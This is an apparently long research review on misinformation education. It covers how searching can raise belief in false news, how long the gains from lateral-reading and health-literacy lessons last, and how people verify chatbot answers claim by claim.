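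The researchers picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, and in most of the experiments participants judged them within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common rating counted as the right answer. In two of the experiments, the researchers instructed one group, but not the other, to search for evidence before judging. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again.

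The table shows how much searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
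| 5. Separate groups, with recorded Google searches | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed theirs to false or misleading.

Searching seems to have made people more trusting in general. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so discernment went up slightly. In the other three, it went down. Whether to recommend searching therefore depends on what people look up. People who check a random sample of the news will mostly confirm true stories, but lessons usually encourage them to check only stories that seem suspicious, and many more of those will be false.

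Other small studies had mixed results. *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023) had 183 young people judge six news items before and after searching. Their accuracy rose by 69% on true items and fell by 16% on false ones. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, searching made 104 people find misleading videos less credible, but they already doubted the videos beforehand.

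### Poor queries return poor sources

Aslett and colleagues explain their result through data voids, which are topics or phrases for which search engines return little reliable material. Low-quality sites often copy each other's stories and use distinctive wording that reputable outlets avoid. A reader who searches for that wording finds the same story on several other sites and takes the repetition as confirmation.

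One article in the fifth experiment warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. When participants searched for "famine" without "engineered", none of their queries returned an unreliable site. When they added "engineered", which assumed the claim they were checking was true, 63% did.

About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the original article from the results narrowed the gap, but the figures were still 57% and 18%. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way.

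Telling people not to paste the headline would not solve the whole problem. Other queries were far more common, so if the 9% holds for false articles, they produced about three-quarters of the searches that turned up an unreliable site. Many of these queries probably borrowed part of the headline. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 765 queries from the fifth experiment and found that people who ended up believing a false article had used more of the headline's words than people who reached the right verdict. Those who reached the right verdict used even fewer in their later queries. They also made slightly more queries, an average of 1.8 compared with 1.5, and got results from more reliable sites.

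The effect on belief follows the same pattern. Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, but neither raised nor lowered it among people who saw only very reliable news sites. The comparison is not randomised, and more skilled people probably wrote better queries, but it suggests that a better search mostly avoids harm and that the searcher still has to work out from the results whether the claim is true.

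The effect may be smaller than these experiments suggest. The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false, and searching did less harm when they agreed. In the fifth experiment, which found the largest effect, 62% of the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the control group, partly because the browser extension was awkward to use. Search engines may also have changed since 2021. But the effect was in the same direction in all five experiments, and it persisted after several months, when better coverage had had time to appear.

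### Telling people to search and teaching them how

Participants in these experiments got instructions, not a lesson in lateral reading. The instructions told them to search by keyword for evidence from another source and to prefer high-quality evidence. If they found nothing from a source they trusted, they were to use the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". A fact-checker would do something else at that point, such as change the query or find out who runs the site. Aslett and colleagues acknowledge that fuller courses teach more. Their experiments fairly test the advice to "look it up", which is essentially the advice many public campaigns give.

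The German trial is a better test of teaching people how to search, and it found small benefits and no backfire. This suggests that even a short lesson can prevent the harm, but the trial also used different people and materials, which may have contributed to the better result.

A single sentence of advice is probably too little. Elsweiler and colleagues asked 200 people in the United States to judge one recent misleading article each, with a search panel beside it. Some saw an ordinary results page, and the others also saw one of four tips: use your own words, read the article's first paragraph before searching, read all the search results before writing a query, or make several queries. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of people's search results.

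Without a tip, 60% of people recognised the article as misleading. The share was between 51% and 57% for each of three tips, and 78% for the tip to read all the results. The 78% is promising but uncertain, because each group had only about 40 people and the best of four tips will often look good by chance. The researchers had not planned to test this outcome and did not. They suspect that some participants thought they already knew how to search and ignored the advice.

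A short lesson for adults should therefore focus on how to word a query and which result to open. For the famine article, it could teach readers to search for food supply forecasts in neutral words, read down the results before clicking, and then search for the name of the site that published the story. The last step is the safest because the query doesn't repeat any of the article's wording.

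## How long do the gains last?

Gains from a page of tips mostly fade within weeks, while a term of lessons can still make a difference a year later. However, the evidence of effects after a year comes from health lessons in East Africa, which taught people to question the reasons behind a claim rather than to look it up. The longest follow-up for lateral reading appears to be about six weeks, in a study with no control group.

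A control group is as important at the follow-up as at the first test. In the trial of lessons in lateral reading or online search with a nationally representative sample of German adults, the untaught group improved too, and after two weeks the taught groups no longer had a detectable lead. A study that retests only people who had the lesson can show whether their scores fell, but not how much of their later scores is due to the lesson.

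### The first few weeks

*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess et al., 2020) tested the advice that Facebook had placed at the top of users' news feeds in 14 countries. In the United States, one group read the ten tips and a control group did not, and both rated the accuracy of mainstream and false headlines on a four-point scale. The tips widened the gap between the ratings of the two kinds of headline by 0.146 points, an improvement of 26.5%. When the same people rated more headlines a median of 20 days later, the effect had shrunk by about two-thirds, to 0.050 points.

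At the second survey, people who had read the tips still rated fewer false headlines as accurate than the control group did (29%, compared with 33%). The tips had at first also made people slightly more doubtful of mainstream news, but this side effect was no longer detectable.

In India, a highly educated online sample read six similar tips. The initial effect was 0.063 points, and by the second survey it was indistinguishable from zero. Many of these readers may never have absorbed the advice, since only 28% of them answered all the questions about it correctly, while 66% of the American readers passed a similar check. Face-to-face interviews in a largely rural part of northern India found no effect even at first. Most of the advice was about looking more closely at the headline or post. Guess and colleagues note that fact-checkers work differently, so these results give little evidence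 of how fast lateral reading fades.

The benefits of ten tips lasted better in the trial by Berger and colleagues, which compared the tips with fact checks. Participants saw true and false Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines and nutrition. One group also saw corrections of some vaccine posts, another read the tips first, and a control group got no help. The fact checks reduced belief in the false vaccine posts but not in the false nutrition posts, which nobody had corrected. The tips reduced belief in the false nutrition posts immediately and in a second round about two weeks later. Both groups knew more of the facts than the control group at first, but only the tips group still did in the second round. Neither intervention made people doubt true posts.

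The comparison shows that general advice can be useful for longer than a specific correction, though it is a little unfair to fact checks, because a correction about vaccines can't help anyone judge a post about protein powder. People who read the tips were also more likely to search for more information while answering, so some of them seem to have started checking without being taught how.

*Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* also reported an effect after four weeks, with discernment 0.21 standard deviations better than in the control group. But the paper's Bayesian test favoured no difference by about four to one, so this is weak evidence that the gains last.

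The best follow-up of lateral reading lessons comes from CTRL-F, a Canadian curriculum that 2,278 middle and high school students completed. Brodsky and colleagues compared 316 of them with 287 untaught students in classes matched by teacher. After the course, the taught students used lateral reading more than the untaught students did. Before the course, students said they preferred some of the strategies but rarely used them, and the course narrowed that gap. Differences in how teachers delivered the lessons did not seem to change the results, although students' demographic characteristics did.

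CTRL-F's *The Evidence* reports that students read laterally 59% of the time, up from 11%. They also mentioned meaningful context in 50% of their answers, up from 9%. A delayed test of 994 taught students, about six weeks after the course, found no decline in lateral reading.

Brodsky and colleagues report the delayed test only for taught students, and at least 678 of the 994 came from classes without a matched control group. The lack of a comparison matters less here than it would for a test of judgement, because untaught students in other trials almost never searched, and test practice is unlikely to explain a figure near 59%. A bigger worry is that more than half of the taught students did not take the delayed test. If keen teachers were more likely to arrange the test, their classes may also have had more reminders.

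### Four months in Bihar

Longer lessons have now worked in a stricter trial in Bihar, one of India's least developed states. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial, which covered 583 villages and about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18. Students in the treatment villages had four 90-minute classes on health misinformation over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Those in the control villages had conversational English classes, so that both groups got the same amount of attention. A state government agency offered the classes as an official course.

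Soon after the course, the students who took it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on discernment than the control students. Four months later, the researchers resurveyed a random sample of 2,059 students and found a difference of 0.26. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.09, even before accounting for students being grouped in villages, so the apparent drop could be due to chance.

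The second survey also included political news, which the classes had not covered. The taught students were better at telling true from false there too, by 0.31 standard deviations. They seem to have learned something general, because memorised facts about snake bites and vaccines would not have helped them judge political stories. Their parents also became better at telling true from false information.

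Amar and colleagues argue that earlier lessons in poorer countries failed partly because they were too short. The media literacy studies they cite as examples lasted between about one minute and one hour. The contrast with the rural Indians whom Guess and colleagues interviewed supports this, although those people were not schoolchildren taking a government course. Only one in ten of the Bihar students owned a mobile phone, so the trial is better evidence about lasting judgement than about lasting search habits.

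### A year in Uganda

The Informed Health Choices project arguably ran a rigorous test of sustained classroom teaching against misinformation before Amar and colleagues, who describe their trial as the first. The project teaches people to judge claims about medical treatments. They learn, for example, that one person's recovery doesn't prove a remedy works and that a fair test compares similar groups of patients.

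In 2016 the project randomly assigned 120 Ugandan primary schools either to teach its lessons or to carry on as usual. Children aged 10 to 12 had nine 80-minute lessons over a term, with a comic-book story, written exercises and class activities. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports how the children did a year later.

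A linked trial randomly assigned 675 parents to hear either a podcast on nearly the same ideas or ordinary public health announcements. Research assistants visited weekly for seven to ten weeks and played two episodes per visit. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast on the ability of parents* (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up of 523 of the parents. Both trials kept their control groups and used multiple-choice tests. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

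| Group | Taught, first test | Control, first test | Taught, a year later | Control, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 62.4 | 43.1 | 68.7 | 53.0 |
| Parents | 67.8 | 52.4 | 58.9 | 52.6 |

The taught children's scores rose during the year, but the control children's rose more, so the adjusted gap between them shrank from 20.0 to 16.7 points. The parents' gap shrank from 15.5 to 6.7 points, and its effect size from 0.83 to 0.32, because those who had heard the podcast forgot much of it.

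Semakula and colleagues report retention of 71% for the parents and 127% for the children. These figures compare each taught group's two scores, after subtracting the score expected from guessing, and don't account for the control group. But untaught parents also scored well above guessing, so some of the parents' "retained" score was never due to the podcast. Measured against the control groups, the parents kept about 43% of the effect and the children about 84%.

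The children's result is less certain than the size of the trial suggests. A year later, 62% of the children in the taught schools took the test, but only 45% in the control schools did. Under extreme assumptions about the missing children, the true gap could be from 6.4 to 26.6 points. It would be as small as 6.4 only if the missing control children were as good as the best taught children, which is unlikely. Nsangi and colleagues also could not explain why the control children had improved so much. If children pick up some of these ideas as they grow older, the lessons may partly have taught them things they would have learned later anyway, and the gap could keep closing.

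Older students have since had a similar course. Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*, pooled three randomised trials with 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. After ten 40-minute lessons, the pass rate was 33.3 percentage points higher in the taught schools. A year later it was 25.6 points higher, though 27% of the students were missing.

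The next table puts the main follow-ups in order of length.

| Study and teaching | Follow-up | Control group kept? | Effect at first | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten tips | About 2 weeks | Yes | Less belief in false posts | Still less belief |
| Guess and colleagues, tips in the US | About 3 weeks | Yes | 0.146 points on a 4-point scale | 0.050 points |
| Guess and colleagues, tips in India, online | Several weeks | Yes | 0.063 points | Not detectable |
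| Brodsky and colleagues, CTRL-F | About 6 weeks | No | Lateral reading up from 11% to 59% | No decline |
| Amar and colleagues, four classes | 4 months | Yes | 0.32 standard deviations | 0.26 |
| Semakula and colleagues, podcast | 1 year | Yes | 15.5 points on the test | 6.7 points |
| Nsangi and colleagues, nine lessons | 1 year | Yes | 20.0 points on the test | 16.7 points |
| Chesire and colleagues, ten lessons | 1 year | Yes | 33.3 points on the pass rate | 25.6 points |

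Few trials run past a few months, and the three one-year results in the table all come from a single project whose team wrote both the lessons and the tests. The length of the follow-up also explains surprisingly little about how much of the effect fades. For example, the American tips lost more of their effect in three weeks than the podcast did in a year.

### Why the children kept more than their parents

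Semakula and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between children and parents. The children had about 12 hours of teaching and the parents about an hour and a half. The children did exercises and discussed examples with a teacher who could correct them, while the parents listened to the podcast alone. The parents also had older habits to overcome, and some held on to beliefs that the podcast contradicted.

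Repetition alone probably doesn't explain it. Both courses ran for a similar number of weeks. The podcast had three recap episodes, and the parents could replay it whenever they liked, but they never had to work out an answer for themselves.

Age is harder to rule out, because everyone who had the exercises was a child and everyone who heard the podcast was an adult. The secondary students were nearly 16 on average and had less than seven hours of lessons, yet they kept about 77% of their advantage in the pass rate. So the result is not limited to young children, but it could still be limited to people at school. We would learn more from a trial that gave adults the exercises than from another podcast trial.

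For adults who learn lateral reading, practice after the course may matter as much as practice during it. Looking up a doubtful claim every week gives them that practice, which they miss if they leave the checking to an AI tool.

### Forgetting the method or not bothering to use it

An effect could fade because people forget what to do, or because they remember but no longer make the effort. The most direct evidence comes from research on psychological inoculation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with 11,759 participants, that tested a written message, the game *Bad News* and short videos. The researchers measured memory with questions about the content, and motivation by asking people how much they wanted to defend themselves against misinformation.

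How much people remembered predicted their later resistance to misinformation better than their motivation did. Motivation seemed to work mainly by helping people remember. A second session improved memory but did not make people more motivated.

These experiments may understate the importance of motivation, though. One group watched a second video that repeated the warning about misinformation but not how to spot it, and this had little effect on their resistance. But the video didn't increase their motivation either, so the result leaves open whether more motivation would have helped. The surveys also prompted everyone to use the skill by asking them to judge posts, which people scrolling through the news at home are not asked to do.

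*Spotting false news and doubting true news* takes the opposite view, that people who believe false news often have the skill but lack a reason to use it. Results outside the test are consistent with this. A year after the podcast, parents who had heard it were about eight percentage points less likely than the control group to say they had thought about the basis of the last health claim they heard, though the difference was only borderline significant. Among the Ugandan children, the taught group had a large lead on the test but was ahead by only about four points on this measure, which could be chance. Guess and colleagues had browsing records for some of their American participants and found no measurable change in visits to false news or fact-checking sites.

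People also retain some lessons better than others. A year after the podcast, parents who had heard it were 19.5 percentage points more likely than those who hadn't to get both questions right on the idea that treatments can harm. Their lead was between 3.3 and 9.4 points on seven of the other eight ideas, and they had no lead on the last. A simple warning was apparently easier to remember than the rules for a fair comparison. This is a problem for lateral reading, because it helps through the choice of queries and search results, which is harder to remember than "be careful online".

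### Repeat lessons

If memory is a large part of the problem, a short repeat lesson should help, and there were signs that it did in two of the three formats. The written message, about the scientific consensus on climate change, had an effect of 0.74 at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect on day 29 was 0.48 among people who reread the message on day eight, although the difference from reading it once was not statistically significant. The game's effect was no longer significant after nine days, and a second game did not produce a detectable effect at 29 days.

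In the last video experiment, people saw a video about manipulative emotional language, with an initial effect of 0.30. Some saw a second video nine days later. The effects 29 days after the first video were:

- 0.23 with no second video
- 0.25 with the same video again
- 0.26 with a video that only repeated the warning
- 0.44 with a video that only repeated how to spot the technique.

A reminder of the method therefore looks like the best choice, but better memory can't fully explain why it works, because watching the original video again improved recall at least as much and hardly improved judgement. Maertens and colleagues also treat answering questions about a lesson as a kind of booster. If they are right, testing everyone in a trial straight after the lesson makes the gains look longer-lasting than they would be for people who are never tested.

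A worked example shows how much a repeat lesson could help. Suppose a course has an effect of 0.4 that halves every three months, a rate assumed to keep the arithmetic simple. After t months the effect is 0.4 × (½)^(t/3). Suppose also that a repeat lesson at six months restores the full 0.4. The last column adds the more hopeful assumption that the effect takes six months to halve after the repeat lesson.

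| Months after the course | No repeat | Repeat at 6 months | Repeat that also slows forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.10, then 0.40 | 0.10, then 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At the start, the average taught student does better than about 66% of untaught students. After a year without a repeat, the figure is 51%, almost no advantage. With a repeat it is 54%, or 58% if forgetting also slows down. Without slower forgetting, the repeat raises the average effect over the year from about 0.14 to 0.22, so most of its benefit comes in the months just after it.

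The gains may fade at very different rates. If each effect in the trials faded at a constant rate, the effect of the American tips halved in about 13 days, that of the podcast in about ten months, that of the Bihar classes in about 13 months and that of the Ugandan school lessons in nearly four years. Two measurements aren't enough to establish whether the rate was constant, and the Bihar estimate is especially uncertain because the effect may not have faded at all. But with a range this wide, a reminder every six months would come far too late for a page of tips and might be more than a well-taught class needs.

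## What changes when the thing to be checked is a chatbot answer?

To check a website, a user leaves it and mostly tries to find out who is behind it. She also has to leave a chatbot's answer to check it, but looking up the chatbot won't show her which of its claims are wrong, so she has to trace each claim that matters to her. Teachers already have lessons on how to do this, but no published trial appears to have taught people lateral reading and then tested them on chatbot answers.

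### One search for a website, one for each claim in an answer

When the professional fact-checkers traced minimumwage.com to a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants, they learned whose case every page on the site presented. This didn't prove any single figure wrong, but they could now look elsewhere for the evidence.

The best-known American lessons depend on this shortcut. *Social media gullibility* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026), by the makers of the Civic Online Reasoning programme, describes teaching students to "vet the messenger" by finding out which organisations are behind a claim and whether they have a conflict of interest.

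Users can also look up a chatbot's maker. They might learn which company runs the model, when its training data end and how often it gets test questions wrong. But an error rate of, say, 5% applies equally to every sentence in an answer, so it gives users a reason to check the answer but doesn't help them choose which sentences to check.

| Step | Website | Chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts the check | An unfamiliar name or a surprising claim | Often only the importance of the decision, because the chatbot is familiar and its answers all look alike |
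| First thing to find out | Who runs the site, and why | Which claims matter, and where each one comes from |
| What one search can settle | How far to trust the whole site | Usually a single claim |
| Typical problem | A slant that affects the whole site | One wrong date, name or qualifier among true statements |
| When to stop | When the reader knows enough to use the site or leave it | When each claim that matters has independent support |

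The two tasks do overlap. Reliable newspapers also get dates wrong, and many chatbots now link to web pages, which have authors. Yang and Lackie (2026), in *Teaching Students to Doubt the Machine*, a presentation for librarians, list the AI tool, its claims and its sources as separate things to evaluate. When an answer includes links, the user has to check both whether the linked page is trustworthy and whether it supports the claim.

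Chatbot users may also find it harder to decide where to look. Search results come in a ranked list, which gives readers some idea of which links to follow. *Conversations over Clicks* (2025) found that such cues were much weaker in chatbot answers. It also describes "verification fatigue", the exhaustion from constant checking. The study draws on its first author's own use of a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how common either problem is.

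### How to check an answer claim by claim

A library guide from Kalamazoo College gives students a procedure for checking answers from ChatGPT and similar tools. Students first break the answer into specific, searchable claims, a step the guide calls fractionation. For each claim, they look for supporting information in a new tab and then decide what is true, misleading or wrong.

Few people will do this for every sentence of a long answer. A more practical version has five steps:

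1. Pick the claims that the decision rests on. Someone who is thinking of buying a vitamin K cream for eczema needs to know whether it works, but can ignore the year in which scientists discovered the vitamin.
2. Open the source that the chatbot cites, and keep following links to the original study or document.
3. Check that the source supports the claim, including any date, number or qualifier.
4. Find an independent source with a search that doesn't repeat the chatbot's wording.
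5. Find out where the sources got their information. Ten pages that copy one article, or that a chatbot wrote from it, count as one source.

The second step often takes more than one click. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes a class that starts from the claim that chocolate improves memory. The AI tool links to a news article about a study, and the article links to the study itself. The study's highlights mention flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa, but they don't mention chocolate. Caulfield says chatbots commonly link to a page about a paper instead of the paper itself.

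A real reference may not support the claim it is cited for, so checking that it exists is not enough. One of the university students interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) had run into invented references, and now asked the chatbot for a link and checked that the paper was real. That check would not have been enough for an example in Laflen (2026), *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, in which Laflen asked Google's Gemini for a paper, with real sources, arguing that buildings should no longer have stairs. Gemini listed three references. Two did not exist, although the organisations it named have pages with similar titles. The third, the World Health Organization's *World Report on Disability*, is real but doesn't call for eliminating stairs.

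Gemini also dated that report 2021, although it came out in 2011. Laflen, who was looking for invented sources, describes the reference as existing "as written". Even an expert checking an answer can miss a wrong detail if she is looking for a different kind of mistake.

Another student treated agreement between chatbots as a check. Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because chatbots learn from much of the same text and search the same web, so they can make the same error. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that something is wrong. The three chatbots gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, so at least two were wrong, and anyone who had asked all three would have known to look further.

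### Which animals passed the mirror test first?

In *The Decision to Verify*, an experiment on whether people check chatbot answers, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked participants which non-primates were the first to show that they recognised themselves in the mirror test. In this test, researchers mark a part of an animal's body that it can see only in a mirror, and watch whether it uses the mirror to inspect the mark. The chatbot told some participants that the answer was Asian elephants, but the correct answer is bottlenose dolphins.

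Looking up the chatbot cannot show whether its answer is right in this case. It ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and could search the web, but the same model produced both the wrong answer and the correct one that other participants saw.

A careless search could reinforce the chatbot's error. The elephant study became more famous than the dolphin study, and Yazan and colleagues found multiple sources that wrongly describe it as the first. They gave the chatbot the wrong answer that was most common in search results, so a user who searched for "elephants first mirror test" would probably find pages that give the same answer. Some AI-generated summaries name Eurasian magpies instead, an error Yazan and colleagues attribute to Reddit posts and Wikipedia. In a 2008 study, magpies were the first non-mammals reported to pass, so this mistake may come from confusing "non-mammal" with "non-primate".

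The chatbot's answer is also partly true. An Asian elephant passed the test, so a user who checks only whether elephants can recognise themselves will find good evidence that they can. The mistake is in the word "first", and the user would need to compare dates to find it.

She could start with the original elephant study, *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss, 2006), which appeared online on 30 October 2006. The researchers tested three elephants at the Bronx Zoo with a mirror almost 2.5 metres tall, and one of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross on her own head. In the abstract, they call elephants the "next logical candidate species" after the recent discovery of self-recognition in dolphins. A user who opened the best source for the chatbot's answer would therefore see within a few lines that the answer was wrong.

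The dolphin study confirms the order. *Mirror self-recognition in the bottlenose dolphin* (Reiss and Marino, 8 May 2001) is dated more than five years before the elephant paper. It reported that two dolphins had used mirrors to investigate marked parts of their bodies, and that until then only humans and great apes had shown convincing evidence of mirror self-recognition.

Diana Reiss worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent. A May 2001 Deseret News report, *dolphins pass mirror test*, also describes dolphins as the first non-primates to pass. The reporter relied on Reiss and Marino for this, but could not have copied it from later pages about elephants.

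The dates show which report came first, but they can't prove that dolphins recognise themselves. A dolphin has no hand or trunk to touch a mark with, so researchers have to interpret how it positions its body in front of the mirror. Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022) note in *Through the looking glass* that scientists have debated which movements should count. Someone who accepted only touching as proof could still make a case for the elephants.

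### Near and far transfer

Transfer means applying a skill learned on one kind of task to another kind. Trattner (2026) explains in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that transfer can be near or far, depending on how much the new task resembles the old one. Most tests of lateral reading have looked at fairly near transfer. For example, the college students who practised on sources about food later judged a website about global warming, a new topic but the same kind of source. Checking a chatbot answer is a bigger step, although it still involves searching and reading the web.

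Psychologists describe two ways a skill can carry over to a new situation. A well-practised habit may start automatically when the situation looks like the old one, or a person may deliberately apply a general principle.

Relying on an automatic checking habit looks unpromising for chatbots. The first move in SIFT is to stop and ask whether a site is familiar, and someone who uses the same chatbot every day will answer yes. They see no unfamiliar logo or organisation that would trigger the habit.

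The deliberate route is more plausible. A student who understands why she shouldn't judge a text by its appearance can apply that lesson to a chatbot as easily as to a website. Once she leaves the chatbot's answer to check it elsewhere, she can use much of what she has learned, such as reading down the search results before clicking and finding out who runs an unfamiliar site.

She might also apply the wrong part of the lesson. If she has learned to ask who is behind a text, she may search for whether ChatGPT is reliable and then accept or reject the whole answer. One of the eighth-graders made a similar mistake after searching for the CDC's reputation, and came to distrust the CDC and an anti-vaccine group equally. Searching for a chatbot's reputation could likewise make her distrust chatbots in general instead of helping her judge their answers.

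### Do existing lessons prepare students for AI answers?

In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, Wineburg and Ziv (2024) argue that the advice for unfamiliar websites also applies to AI. They object to telling students to doubt whatever sounds fishy, since students don't yet know much, which is why they are in school. One of them asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. It answered that an unknown British soldier had started the fighting and that two or three British soldiers had died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed. Neither mistake would sound odd to most students, but a search could reveal both.

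Wineburg and Ziv would also teach students how chatbots work and why they invent references. So although they think the search skills are the same, they don't claim that lessons about websites are enough.

Laflen agrees about lateral reading but not about older teaching, and rejects the belief stated in the chapter's title. Traditional lessons teach vertical reading, which has students look for marks of scholarship that an AI text can imitate. Laflen thinks lateral reading does prepare students, and a technical writing class provides some support for this view. Each student asked ChatGPT to define a term related to electronic waste and compared the result with three to five definitions found online. Most of ChatGPT's definitions were accurate, but one student who had asked about "end of use" found that the definition better fitted a similar term, "end of life". She had known neither term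 beforehand.

This shows that a beginner can find a subtle error by reading laterally. But the students were told to check, and the exercise had no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of what they would do with an answer at home. They first looked up which version of ChatGPT they were using and what training data it had, which is about as close as one can get to investigating the source of an AI answer. But they found the mistake by comparing the answer with other definitions.

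Caulfield used to agree that nothing needed to change. Teachers had been asking him since 2022 what SIFT for AI would look like, and he would answer that "the SIFT of AI is SIFT". Around a conference in October 2024, he decided that teachers wanted something that would do for AI what SIFT had done for web searches, though he still thinks SIFT works. His new framework has three steps: "get it in, track it down, follow up". The chocolate class skips the first step, because students click a link that brings up an initial AI response. They then track down the original study and ask the tool for a table of evidence and rebuttals, which they discuss.

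Students therefore use the AI to help check. In *Look before you leap*, Caulfield argues that this can work better than clicking through search results. A user with a question about eczema can ask for links only to medical associations, or ask whether a journal is well respected before opening it. This probably saves time and avoids some bad pages, but the chatbot's opinion of the journal is another claim that could be wrong. Caulfield does tell students to eventually ground claims outside the chatbot.

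It is less clear that students who check this way become better at checking by themselves. Caulfield expects them to build knowledge as they explore what the AI finds. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims better with an AI's help, but their accuracy before getting that help did not detectably improve from session to session. The study had no group that worked without AI for the four weeks, so it can't show whether ordinary practice would have done more.

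Some evidence also suggests that willingness to check isn't the main difficulty. In the study that included the student with the invented references, 91.6% of students agreed that verification was part of how they used AI, but they reported less growth in their ability to judge whether an answer was accurate. Self-reports have been unreliable for lateral reading, and these probably overstate how much the students check. The pattern still resembles the classroom trials, in which searching improved more than judgement.

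### Lessons without a trial

Teachers began to combine lateral reading with chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Social Studies, ChatGPT, and Lateral Reading* (Yell, 2023) appeared in a magazine for social studies teachers about six months later.

Complete lesson plans for checking chatbot answers are now available. The Digital Inquiry Group, successor to the Stanford group that developed Civic Online Reasoning, produced *AI Chatbot Claims* with the civics organisation iCivics. Students learn how chatbots produce information and then use lateral reading to investigate a chatbot's claims. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson from Stanford in which students learn to define lateral reading, apply it to a topic, evaluate AI responses for accuracy and prompt an AI for better information.

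Libraries give more varied advice. Yang and Lackie surveyed 80 library web pages on AI literacy and evaluation and found methods that included SIFT and lateral reading but also the CRAAP test and "AI as a Judge". A student could therefore learn from one library to leave an AI answer and check other sources, and from another to rate the features of the answer itself.

No published trial seems to show that students who take these lessons catch more errors in chatbot answers. There also appears to be no trial in which students learned lateral reading on websites and were then tested on chatbot answers. Trials of AI literacy training are the closest substitute, but that training covers how AI systems work and fail rather than how to read laterally.

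Trattner's proposed method for testing transfer would suit such a trial, although he designed it for people who practise with AI fact-checking tools. It requires claims that participants haven't seen before, a delay after the practice, and comparison groups. Researchers could randomly assign some classes to lateral reading lessons about websites, others to the same lessons about chatbots, and the rest to lessons on an unrelated subject. Some weeks later, all the students would judge chatbot answers containing both true and false details, with access to the web. If the website group did as well as the chatbot group, schools could keep their existing lessons. If the website group left the answers to search the web just as often but caught fewer errors, schools would need to teach claim-by-claim checking separately.

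## Do people check chatbot answers when they easily can?

Some people check nearly every chatbot answer and others check none. People seem about as likely to check a correct answer as a wrong one. Few open the links a chatbot supplies.

### A chatbot with a search button

Yazan and colleagues, whose experiment included the question about mirror tests, asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, with working links to sources. Three of the six answers were wrong. A button under the chat window opened a Google search for the question, and people could also message the chatbot or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

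Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary (non-AI) websites for all six questions, 63 for none and 54 for some. Everyone saw as many wrong answers as right ones, so the 145 who always or never used websites can't have been checking wrong answers more often than right ones. Across the whole group, the odds of visiting a website were almost the same for right and wrong answers, but the margin of error was wide enough that there could still be a moderate difference.

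We should expect this if, as Steyvers and colleagues found, people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them. Users who check only the answers that sound wrong will therefore probably miss many errors.

People also seem to check less selectively than they think. Afterwards, 115 participants said they checked only under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong, but only 54 had used websites for some questions and not others. Some of the rest may have varied their use of AI tools instead.

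Many of the checks were probably brief, since the median was one ordinary page per question and the search results page that the button opened apparently counted as an ordinary page. The chatbot's own links made up about 1% of the ordinary pages visited (roughly 20 of 2,000). People who checked nearly always ran their own searches, so they rarely found out whether the cited source supported the answer.

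Everyday checking may be less common than this, because participants knew the extension was logging their visits, had a search button in front of them and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Most people who started the survey abandoned it when they learned about the extension, so those who stayed may also be unusual.

The error rate was also artificial. Yazan and colleagues planned to reuse questions that search-enabled chatbots had answered incorrectly, but newer models got most of them right, so the researchers had to write five of the six questions themselves.

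### Trust and a friendly tone

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. Their trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they measured it after the six questions. Someone who had just looked up three answers and found them wrong would presumably report less trust, so the link between trust and checking may exist partly because checking lowered trust.

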